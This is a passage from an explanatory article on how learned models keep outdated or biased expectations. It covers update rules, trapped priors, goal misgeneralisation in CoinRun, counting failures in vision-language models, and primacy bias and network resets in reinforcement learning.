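# Outdated and biased expectations in learned predictive models

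## What a prior is in a learned model, and why it can outlast the facts

A learned predictive model is a computer program whose expectations come from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Chess programs, robot controllers and chatbots all contain such models. A model's prior is the extent to which it favours some predictions over others before it takes account of the current evidence. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, the branch of probability theory that treats learning as the revision of degrees of belief. There, the prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the new data, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. A statistician can write a prior down in advance, but a trained model's prior is produced by its earlier data and training procedure, and often nobody knows exactly what it is.

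A prior is useful because without one, a model would have to learn everything again from each new input. But the prior comes from data that belong to a particular time and place. A delivery robot that learned its routes before a bridge closed will still plan to cross the bridge. It may correct this expectation after one failed crossing or keep it through hundreds, depending mostly on how the model weighs new evidence against old and whether new evidence reaches it at all.

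### Where a model stores its expectations

Much of the research on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, set out the basic terms. An agent (the program that makes the decisions) observes the state of its environment and selects an action. It then receives a reward, which is a number, and the environment passes to its next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value of a state s under a policy is the future reward that the agent can expect from there:

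V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | S₁ = s]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent does not know these true values, so it estimates them from past rewards. From here on, "value function" means that estimate. It stores only numbers, so a corridor that used to lead to a prize has a high value with no record of why.

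Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts the next state and reward for each action. The agent uses it to plan, or to generate practice data without acting in the real environment. If someone locks a door and the world model isn't updated, it will keep generating data in which the agent walks through that door. Many agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they continue to train on. Engineers keep old experience partly to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning when it trains only on new data.

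A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its expectations are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call the information in the weights parametric knowledge, to distinguish it from information in the prompt or a retrieved document. Developers who turn a language model into an agent that operates software often train it further with outcome-reward reinforcement learning (RL), which bases the reward only on whether an attempt succeeds or fails. That single reward does not show which expectation during the attempt was wrong.

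After training, a model's weights are fixed, so it can adapt only through its input. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt this way, using a growing history of actions and rewards in their context (the material the model reads before each decision). While the task stays the same, a longer history gives the agent more evidence. After the task changes, part of that history is out of date, though it may become accurate again if the old conditions return. An agent can therefore have outdated expectations because of its context, even when its weights are not at fault.

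A prior can also be an explicit generalisation, a rule in words or code that covers many cases and that someone can check against them, such as "the key opens the chest unless it has failed twice". A person can read such a rule and change one clause of it, which nobody can do with a prior stored in a million weights.

### Stale priors, biased priors and reasonable caution

A stale prior is an expectation that was once correct but no longer is because the world changed. It can arise only in a non-stationary environment, where rewards or rules change while the agent is acting. The moment of change is called the changepoint. Run and Ding distinguish abrupt switches, gradual drift, and conditions that come and go. For each, they ask whether the agent can observe the change directly or must infer it from its effects.

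Many successful systems don't have this problem. Gazi and colleagues cite an agent that trained entirely in simulation and then beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo with a fixed policy. The physics and scoring stayed the same even though the opponents varied. They contrast this with a phone app that learns when to send people health prompts. Its users differ between deployments, and health technology changes within a few years, so a policy that worked for one group of users may not work for the next.

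A biased prior is an expectation skewed by unrepresentative training data or by the learning process itself, whether or not anything has changed since training. A diagnostic model trained on patients at a specialist hospital will overestimate how common serious illness is in a village surgery from its first day there. A prior can be both biased and stale. The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. Discarding old data can fix a stale prior, but it does little for a biased one if the recent data come from the same skewed source.

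Gazi and colleagues note that an environment with fixed rules can look non-stationary when the agent observes only part of its state. For example, a vending machine that works only while a hidden tank is full will seem to behave differently from day to day. The agent would do better to learn how the tank affects the machine than to keep revising its estimate of whether the machine works.

A slow response is not always a fault, either. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) includes a short calculation that shows this for a choice between two hypotheses. Let b₂ be the probability that a test comes out positive if Hypothesis 2 is true, and b₁ the probability of a positive if Hypothesis 1 is true, with b₂ the larger. If the prior for Hypothesis 2 exceeds (1 − b₁)/(2 − b₁ − b₂), a correct reasoner will choose Hypothesis 2 whatever the test shows. For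 a test that is right 80% of the time under either hypothesis, the threshold is 0.8. Someone who starts out 90% confident in Hypothesis 2 should fall to 69% after one contrary result and keep the same choice. After a second, they should fall to 36% and switch. An observer who watched only the choices would see no reaction to the first result, although the belief had moved by 21 points. For simple tasks, one can calculate exactly how many contrary results justify a switch, and only resistance beyond that number is a fault.

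### Two rules for updating an estimate

The simplest learning problem has no states to move between, only options that pay different amounts. An agent can estimate an option's value by averaging everything the option has ever paid. It does not need to store the whole list. After the nth payment r, it moves its estimate V a fraction of the way towards r:

V ← V + (1/n)(r − V)

This is the sample average. The bracket is the surprise, the gap between what came and what the estimate predicted, and the fraction 1/n shrinks as experience accumulates. The alternative is to keep the fraction constant:

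V ← V + α(r − V)

With a constant step size α, a payment made k trials ago has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ in the estimate, so each payment loses influence as newer ones arrive. With α = 0.1, the latest payment counts for 10% of the estimate and one from 20 trials earlier for about 1.2%.

Suppose an option has given a reward of 0.8 on each of 1,000 trials and now gives 0.2. Another option gives 0.5, which the agent already estimates correctly, and the agent always takes the option with the higher estimate. If the agent averages all past rewards equally, its estimate for the first option after m further trials is (800 + 0.2m)/(1,000 + m). The first low reward reduces the estimate only from 0.8 to 0.7994. The estimate reaches 0.5 at m = 1,000, so the agent switches after 1,001 trials, having lost about 300 units of reward compared with switching immediately. If the agent instead uses a constant step size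 of α = 0.1, its estimate after m trials is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9ᵐ. This is 0.519 after six trials and 0.487 after seven, so the agent switches after seven trials and loses about 2 units.

With these rewards, the averaging agent always needs slightly more new trials than it had old ones, so the longer an option has succeeded, the more slowly the agent responds when it fails. The constant-step agent takes 7 trials whether the option yielded 0.8 for a hundred trials or a million.

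The faster rule gives noisier estimates. If the option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, the average is the same but single results vary with a standard deviation σ of 0.4. A constant-step estimate then keeps fluctuating around the true value, with a long-run standard deviation of σ√(α/(2 − α)). For α = 0.1 this is 0.092, about the same as the error from averaging only 19 trials.

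| Update rule | New trials before the switch (steady payments) | Standard deviation of the estimate (payments of 1 or 0, no change) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average after 1,000 trials | 1,001 | 0.013 |
| α = 0.01 | 69 | 0.028 |
| α = 0.1 | 7 | 0.092 |
| α = 0.5 | 2 | 0.231 |

If the rival option yielded 0.7 instead of 0.5, an estimate with α = 0.1 would fall below 0.7 on about one trial in seven even though nothing had changed. The best value of α depends on how often the world changes and how noisy the rewards are, and the agent usually knows neither.

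### How an outdated estimate survives

The averaging agent's prior persists because old data outweigh new, which is the simplest way a prior can persist. Neural networks do not take simple averages, but old examples have a similar effect on them when they far outnumber recent ones in a replay buffer or a body of training text. Deleting the old examples is also risky because the network may forget things that are still true, and old facts may become true again under what Run and Ding call recurring conditions.

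An estimate can also survive because the agent never gathers the evidence against it. Both update rules revise only the estimate for the option the agent has just tried. Suppose the first option keeps returning a reward of 0.8 while the second improves from 0.5 to 0.9. An agent that always takes the option with the higher estimate will never try the second, so its estimate there stays at 0.5 after a million trials, even with a larger α. Overestimates get corrected because the agent acts on them and receives less than it predicted, but underestimates persist because the agent avoids the option. The noise of the faster rule adds to this problem, because one unlucky run can push a good option's estimate below the other's, after which the agent stops trying it and the estimate stays too low.

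The usual remedy is exploration, which means trying options that look worse. If the agent picks at random on one trial in ten, it tries the second option about once in 20 trials. With α = 0.1, the estimate needs 14 such trials to climb past 0.8, so the agent takes about 280 trials to discover the improvement. Before the second option improves, exploring lowers the agent's average reward by 0.015 per trial. That loss matters little in a simulation but can be serious with people. Gazi and colleagues point out that someone who receives badly chosen health prompts may delete the app, which ends the supply of evidence.

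Looking for evidence on one's own side can be reasonable, however. In the main model of Brody and colleagues, an observer chooses which of many sources to consult before deciding between two hypotheses, and each source has a measurable slant. When the hypotheses are equally likely, a neutral source minimises the chance of a wrong decision. As one hypothesis becomes more probable, the best source leans steadily further towards it. The result relies on a broader theory of probability, taken from quantum physics, in which two observations need not have a joint distribution. It also gives only limited support for avoiding contrary evidence, because the observer still tests the favoured hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, a source very close to it will almost certainly give a positive answer, so a negative answer would all but refute it. An agent that has abandoned an option no longer tests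 it at all, and the option may change, whereas the hypotheses in the model are fixed.

### Evidence that arrives and is discounted

The hardest case to explain is an expectation that does not weaken despite repeated contrary evidence. The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander has popularised the term "trapped prior" for this problem in the human mind. He argues that the brain combines raw sensation with context, including what it already expects, and that the person experiences only the mixture. Suppose a man with a phobia of dogs sits in a room with a placid Rottweiler. The raw evidence is reassuring, but he expects danger so strongly that the hour feels terrifying. He remembers it as another terrifying hour with a dog, and his fear grows. Alexander thinks emotion makes this more likely, but that a slightly wrong procedure for combining prior and experience is enough to cause it. He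 extends the idea to politics with a 1979 experiment in which conservatives and liberals read the same two conflicting studies on capital punishment, and both groups became more certain of what they already thought.

Critics replied that a strong prior alone cannot do this. In Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival. The prior affects where the belief ends up but not which direction it moves. Suppose someone is 99% sure that dogs are dangerous, and calm behaviour is half as likely if they are dangerous as if they are not. Each calm dog halves the odds, so the first lowers them from 99:1 to 49.5:1, and after seven the probability that dogs are dangerous is 44%. Alexander conceded that any reasonable weighting ought to leave the experience a little less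 frightening than the expectation, and that he could not explain why the fear fails to fade.

The best answer from that discussion is double-counting. Suppose that 99 of a person's last 100 encounters with dogs were dangerous, and the next dog wags its tail, which a dangerous dog does half as often as a safe one. The chance that this dog is dangerous is now 98%. A correct reasoner adds 0.98 of a dangerous encounter to the tally, and the expected share of dangerous encounters falls from 99% to 98.99%. A person who rounds the verdict to "dangerous" adds a whole encounter, and the share rises to 99.01%. The difference is tiny, but the share has moved in the wrong direction, and the same error recurs with every friendly dog. The person has counted the prior twice, first in judging the dog and again in recording that judgement as if it were an observation.

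Economists have modelled this formally. In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019) describe agents who interpret each ambiguous signal in light of their current belief and then update on that interpretation. This "double updating" produces confirmation bias, and the beliefs of two agents who see the same evidence can move further apart. Suppose two people start out 60% and 40% confident in a claim and read ten reports that favour neither side. If each counts every report as two-to-one evidence for the view they already think likelier, they finish above 99.9% and below 0.1%. But in a 2017 working paper of the same title, Fryer, Harms and Jackson argued that such updating is close to optimal for an agent that has to interpret ambiguous signals and cares little enough about the distant future.

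A prior can also outlast the facts because of how trust in the source is updated, an explanation Brody and colleagues review among earlier accounts of confirmation bias. Say I am 99% sure of a claim and 80% sure that a witness is reliable, where a reliable witness always tells the truth and an unreliable one tosses a coin. If the witness contradicts me, correct updating lowers my belief to 92% and my trust to 7%, and four more contradictions lower the belief to 43%. This requires me to remember how the two opinions are linked, because if the claim is false, the witness is probably reliable. If I save a little memory by storing them as separate numbers, as though they were independent, the belief falls to 92%, then 90%, and stays at about 90% however often the witness contradicts me. The belief is then a trapped prior in the full sense, because further contradictions discredit the witness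 instead of the claim.

The critics' reply therefore holds for a reasoner who does the whole calculation, includes the true hypothesis among those it considers and gives it a probability above zero. No practical learner is guaranteed to meet all three conditions. Still, two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and move further apart because they trust different sources, so their divergence does not prove that either is trapped. In a machine, we can check whether the model's own predictions return to it as data. This happens when an agent trains on practice runs generated by its own world model, because the rewards in those runs are the model's predictions rather than rewards from the environment.

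## An agent that learned where the coin always was

The best-known demonstration of a biased prior uses CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how agents perform on levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level, has to get past obstacles, and receives a reward only for collecting the single coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

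Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When tested on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that died or got stuck would instead show a failure of capability.

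Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. On 50,000 levels with a displaced coin, their trained agent collected the coin 59.13% of the time. The coin often lies on the agent's route, so a policy that ignored the screen and switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right still collected it 55.50% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues think better obstacle avoidance could explain the entire difference of 3.63 percentage points. In one level, the trained agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in plain view behind the agent.

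Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the coin less often than that baseline predicts, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

### Several rules fit the same behaviour

More training on the same kind of level would not have fixed this. On every training level, reaching the end and reaching the coin were the same event, so both rules earned the same rewards. Each level was equally likely under both rules, so by Bayes' rule no number of them could change the odds. Which rule the agent learned therefore depended on the learning process. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler for the network to represent or provides more frequent feedback than the real one.

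A maze experiment illustrates the effect of frequent feedback. The agent collected keys to open chests and received a reward for each chest it opened. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

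To find out which rule an agent follows, an experimenter has to build a situation in which the candidates predict different behaviour. For CoinRun, at least three rules fit the training levels:

| Rule | Coin at the end | Coin in the middle | End wall that the agent can walk through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Go to the end wall | Runs to the end | Passes the coin, stops at the wall | Stays at the wall or comes back to it |
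| Keep moving right | Runs to the end | Passes the coin, stops at the wall | Walks through the wall and continues |

Moving the coin ruled out only the possibility that the agent had learned to go to the coin. To test what it had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and walked through it every time, which supports the explanation that it had learned to keep moving right.

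The agent's value function and policy had learned different wrong expectations, so correcting the value function would not necessarily have corrected the policy. Langosco and colleagues compared the value function's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the permeable-wall test, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall and fell after the agent had passed through.

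The rules in the table are descriptions people wrote after watching the agent. Nothing shows that the network contains them in that form, and Langosco and colleagues accept that other rules might fit. A CoinRun agent cannot report its rule in words (a later section covers models that can try), so most of the evidence comes from its behaviour.

It is also hard to predict which rule an agent will learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, then tested each on 276 pairs of objects. In contrast to the earlier result, shape usually mattered more than colour, and a cross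 mattered most of all. The two experiments used different objects and training set-ups, so neither gives a general ranking of features.

Brown and Young found that the preferences were orderly. They gave each object a single score for a given agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often for about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. The preferences also depended on history. Agents trained on one goal and then another kept some preference for features of the original goal, even when those features had no part in the new one. Retraining on better data can therefore leave some of an agent's old preferences in place.

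### The same failure in models that answer questions about pictures

The CoinRun agent was a small network that learned one game from scratch. Vision-language models, language models that also accept images, learn from enormous collections of text and pictures, and they make a similar mistake. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things and asked models to count the altered part. They gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed a piece from a chessboard. They worded the questions neutrally, for example "How many legs does this animal have?"

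On the unaltered pictures, all five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) scored 100%. On the altered ones they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the one that Vo and colleagues had predicted from the familiar version or the surrounding pattern. For animal legs, accuracy was 2.12%. Yes-or-no questions about optical illusions raised the overall average, because the models scored 50.87% on them, about the same as random guessing. The average for the other six tasks is 11.4%.

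A model could get a perfect score on ordinary pictures by counting the legs or by recalling how many legs the animal usually has, because both methods give the same answer for a normal dog. That score was therefore as uninformative as the CoinRun agent's success in training, and only a picture of a dog with an abnormal number of legs could show which method the model used.

Poor vision, rather than a biased prior, seems to explain part of the result. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the same benchmark, so some of the pictures are hard. But Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision components, and it answered the leg-counting question with 95.26% accuracy. That output therefore contained the information needed, and the rest of the model failed to use it. Removing the background, which weakens the prior by making the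 subject harder to recognise, raised average accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of answers that matched the expected number to 35.12%. That share fell by about 41 points while accuracy rose by only 21, so roughly half of the answers that no longer matched the expected number were still wrong.

Newer models do better, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, mostly with small counts. The models chose from four answers. Their average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, behind the much smaller open-weight model Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%. People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures,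 but that figure is based on the majority answer of 25 people per picture, and an individual would probably do worse.

The usual number accounted for 77% of the models' errors, compared with about a third if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. The models were also much more likely to give the usual number when a part was missing (64–67% of answers) than when there was an extra one (22–36%), perhaps because an extra part is easier to notice.

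Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main test, which probably lowered the scores. When they switched it on for four open-weight models, accuracy on altered images rose by only 3.8 points. Warning the models that some images were digitally altered added 4.3 points across all 16 models. Neither closed model was its developer's strongest by autumn 2026, so the results do not show what the best systems can do with unlimited reasoning.

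In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models crops and enlargements of the altered region. These helped the two closed models they tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but made little difference to several open models or made them perform worse. The prompts mentioned the usual fact before asking the question, which makes the test harder than Vo and colleagues' test. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones.

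At least one developer appears to have made large gains on the original benchmark. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* claims industry-leading scores on it, and AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that compiles benchmark results, lists the later Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6%. That figure is second-hand and needs confirmation. If it is right, the model may be counting what is in the picture, or its training may have included many five-legged animals. Because the benchmark has been public since 2025, separating these explanations would require testing the model on new kinds of alteration.

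### Varied training data, and who decides what to vary

If the training data fit several rules, the natural remedy is to add cases that fit only the right one. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agents missed it far less often in testing, and larger shares reduced the misses further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

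It is surprising that 2% was enough, because the incentive to seek the coin is so small. By Armstrong and colleagues' figures, a policy that ignores the coin still collects it on 55.5% of levels where it is displaced. If the coin is displaced on 2% of levels, that policy misses the reward on fewer than one level in a hundred (0.02 × 0.445 ≈ 0.009).

In other tasks a few such cases are not enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove why this can happen in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If the total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and the wrong rule fails on a share α of the training levels, an agent following that rule loses at most α on average. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with the agent still following the wrong rule. In their experiments, a simulated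 mouse trained on mazes where the cheese was nearly always in one corner. It did not learn to go to the cheese until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, placing it away from the dish in about 1% of the mazes was enough to teach the mouse to ignore the dish. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun may therefore not be enough in a new task.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to make better use of rare cases by selecting levels according to regret, the gap between the best achievable reward on a level and the reward the agent obtained. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. A program that selects high-regret levels will therefore find the ones where the cheese has been moved, even if nobody has specified that position matters.

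In principle, an agent that can see the whole level could play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. If training gets the agent's worst regret down to ε, its average regret is at most ε on any mixture of the available levels, including mixtures it never trained on. In practice, the best version coped with every non-zero share of displaced levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But that version relied on an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which is rarely available outside simple mazes. When the method used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary random sampling in the maze with keys and chests.

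Selecting levels also doesn't help with a case that the level generator never produces. When no training level had displaced cheese, the method worked only if the program was allowed to edit levels in ways that could move the cheese. Someone had to let the cheese's position vary and supply a reward that was still correct when it did. For CoinRun this is easy in hindsight, since the experimenters had fixed the coin's position themselves. A developer who wants a model to count properly can add pictures of five-legged dogs to the training data, but also has to think of missing wings and extra chess squares. Vo and colleagues found that putting examples of altered animals with the correct counts in the prompt did not help. Developers of software agents also have to choose what to vary in training environments, which a later section covers.

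Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid the need for foresight by using unlabelled data from the new situation. Their method used images from 50 levels with displaced coins, without any rewards, to produce two candidate goals that both fitted the original training. A person then looked at an example of each and picked the coin. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin on 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, collected it on 65.42%. The gain is real but modest for a paper presented in its title as a solution to the problem. The algorithm is proprietary and was tested only on CoinRun, and it still needs access to the changed levels before the agent has to perform in them.

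More varied training data cannot settle every case either. When the agent trained on yellow lines chose the yellow gem over the red line, it made a mistake only if its designers cared about lines. Until they decide whether they do, they cannot correctly label the extra training data.

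## Agents that overfit their first experiences

The CoinRun agent never saw the levels that would have corrected it, but other agents have the evidence they need in their replay buffers and still fail to learn from it. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) attribute this failure to the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience (to fit those particular examples too closely) in a way that damages later learning. The early data are unrepresentative because the agent collects them before it can do the task. The result is a biased prior rather than a stale one, since the environment's rules need not change for this to happen.

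### Too much training on too little data

An agent with a replay buffer can train on its stored experience many times between actions. The replay ratio, also called the update-to-data ratio, is the number of training updates per environment step. A high ratio makes sense when new experience is hard to collect, as it is on a real robot. But at the start the buffer holds very little, so an agent with a high ratio trains on the same few steps over and over.

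Nikishin and colleagues tested an extreme case of this with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling simulated bodies. SAC trains an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. The agent had to make a four-legged body run. After it had collected 100 steps of experience, they updated it 100,000 times on those steps alone, then returned to the usual one update per step. Nearly a million steps later, the agent had still not recovered. Adding a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation, did not help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

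By then the original 100 steps made up about 0.01% of the buffer, so they were not outweighing the new data, unlike the old data of the averaging agent described earlier. Either the heavy training had damaged the network, or the new data were useless because an agent that can't run records mostly failed attempts at running.

Nikishin and colleagues separated these possibilities with a less artificial experiment. They trained an SAC agent with nine updates per step and no special treatment at the start, and it also did badly on the running task. They then gave its replay buffer to a newly initialised copy of the agent, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. So the failing agent had collected good enough data, and the problem was in its network. The experiment does not show what was wrong with the network, and researchers later disagreed about it.

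### Resetting the network and keeping the data

If a fresh network can learn from the old buffer, an agent can rescue itself by replacing its own network. The reset method of Nikishin and colleagues works as follows:

1. Train the agent normally for a fixed number of steps.
2. Replace the weights in the last layers of its networks with new random values.
3. Keep everything in the replay buffer.
4. Resume normal training at once, and repeat the reset at regular intervals.

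The number of layers reset depended on the algorithm. SAC, which received measurements such as joint positions, had all its layers reset every 200,000 steps. DrQ, which learns control from images, had the last three of its seven layers reset at the same interval. SPR, which plays Atari video games, had only the last of its five layers reset, every 20,000 steps. Resetting SPR's whole network made it perform noticeably worse, probably because relearning to interpret the screen takes too long.

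Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 games that allows the agent only a small amount of play. It scales scores so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 1. Resets raised SPR's interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) from 0.380 to 0.478. The ordinary mean rose more, from 0.578 to 0.911, but over half of that increase came from one game, Up N Down, where the raw score rose from about 8,900 to 60,200. Scores fell in eight games, mostly by modest amounts, but in Pong the average score dropped from 2.1, a narrow win, to −9.0, a clear loss.

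On ten control tasks with a maximum score of about 1,000, the benefit depended on the replay ratio. These are the interquartile means for SAC with its default one-step value targets:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets appear to lower the score, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A reset network then gets only 200,000 updates before the next reset, compared with 6.4 million at 32 updates per step, and may not have time to relearn. At 32 updates per step, resets more than double the score. A fairer comparison, between the best result in each column (500 and 651), shows a gain of 30%. A reset takes almost no computation, but the agent that scored 651 made 32 times as many updates as the one that scored 500.

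Some tasks didn't need resets. In cheetah-run, where a two-legged body has to run, SAC succeeded without them even at 32 updates per step. Resets there only caused brief drops in performance, from which the agent recovered within a few thousand steps. Such drops matter little in simulation but could be unacceptable in a machine doing real work. The agent recovers quickly because resets leave the replay buffer intact. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's buffer, the agent had to learn almost from scratch after each reset.

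Resetting DrQ's layers to their original random values worked about as well as drawing new ones, so an unlucky starting point was not the cause.

### Value estimates that grow without limit

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, proposed a different diagnosis. They repeated the over-training experiment on an easier task, spinning an object with a simulated finger. They collected 1,000 random steps and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. More updates delayed later learning, but many agents eventually recovered. The difference in tasks may partly explain why they and Nikishin and colleagues disagree about whether agents can recover.

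Hussing and colleagues found that the critic's estimates began at a sensible level and then grew enormously, even for the states and actions in its training data. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the discounted rewards from any state can add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An overfitted critic should instead be accurate on the steps it has trained on, however badly it does elsewhere.

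The growth is possible because the critic learns partly from its own predictions. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, training moves the estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) → r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the actor would now choose in s′. The agent may never have tried it, in which case the estimate Q(s′, a′) has never been checked against a reward. Suppose no reward is available, so the true value is 0, but the critic starts with an estimate of 1. Suppose also that the network generalises so that its estimate for the untried action is always 1.05 times its estimate for the recorded one. Each time the critic fits its target, the estimate grows by a factor of 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395. After 100 rounds it is about 48, and after 200 it is above 2,000. The critic is being trained on its own predictions, which is the danger described in the first section.

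Two experiments support this account. When Hussing and colleagues forced the actor to stay close to actions in the buffer, the estimates still grew, but much less. The second experiment changed the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. SAC normally uses Adam, which scales each change using a running average of past squared gradients. In a version of the network with smoother activation functions, replacing Adam with a simpler optimiser that lacks this scaling almost eliminated the problem.

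Hussing and colleagues rescale the input to the critic's last layer, a list of numbers x that summarises the state and action. They divide x by its length, so that it always has length 1 and only the last layer can set the scale of the values. This one-line change leaves the agent's experience and learned weights alone. With it, the agent began learning immediately even after 100,000 updates on the first 1,000 steps. On a benchmark of 15 control tasks, the modified agent did about as well with 8 updates per step as an ordinary agent with resets did with 32.

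### Testing the two explanations against the reset results

The success of resets does not distinguish between the explanations, because a reset removes inflated value estimates along with everything else the network has learned. Nikishin and colleagues saw runaway value estimates in one task, walker-stand, and resets corrected them. A more informative test is whether resets still help an agent whose value estimates are under control.

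At 32 updates per step, Hussing and colleagues' modified agent improved when they also reset its actor, and improved further when they reset both the actor and the critic. That last combination had the best mean and interquartile mean of all the methods they compared. In hopper-hop, a task in which a one-legged body must hop, ordinary SAC with resets beat the modified agent. SAC keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate, and Hussing and colleagues suspected that this made the modified agent too pessimistic on this task. With a single critic, the modified agent beat ordinary SAC with resets there, but using one critic made learning unstable on some other tasks.

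In a cleaner test, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026, *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*) trained large critics without normalisation on HalfCheetah, another running task, at 16 updates per step. The value estimates stayed bounded in every run, yet periodic resets led to a higher final return in all six pairs of runs. On Walker2d, normalising the critic's layers cut diverging runs from 17 out of 32 to none, but it also lowered the median return. Preventing divergence is therefore not enough to make an agent learn well. Divergence is also not inevitable at high update ratios, since networks of ordinary size kept their values bounded on Walker2d at 16 updates per step, at least for 40,000 steps.

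Resetting the network while keeping its data works only if the old network has already found some reward. Hussing and colleagues showed this with a set of tasks that involve controlling a simulated dog. SAC with resets did no better than random actions because its buffer contained almost nothing useful for a fresh network to learn from. The modified agent learned these tasks well even at one update per step.

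Runaway values thus seem to cause many of the worst failures, but resets also correct something else. Designers have since reduced the need for resets. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes CrossQ+WN, which normalises the network's activations and weights and works reliably without resets at up to five updates per step. But normalisation has not removed the need for resets everywhere. *FIRE* (2026) uses SAC with SimBa, a more recent network design, as its baseline because earlier work had failed to take that combination beyond one update per step without resets. The FIRE method reinitialises the network in a way designed to preserve more of what it has learned, and it matched or beat full resets in the tests.

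### A wrong expectation or a lost ability to learn

A network can have a wrong expectation and still be able to correct it. The constant-step and averaging agents in the first section had the same wrong estimate, but the constant-step agent corrected it far sooner. Researchers call a neural network's ability to change in response to new data its plasticity. An agent that has lost plasticity will learn slowly even about things it had no prior expectations about.

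Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that a network can become worse at learning new tasks as it trains on more of them. They trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, such as cats and houses, then moved it to a new pair, and repeated this for thousands of pairs. The tasks did not get harder, and the researchers reset the output layer each time so that the network's old answers could not interfere. Accuracy reached as much as 88% on early pairs. By the 2,000th, the network did about as well as, or worse than, a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. This differs from catastrophic forgetting because the network was tested only on the new pair each time.

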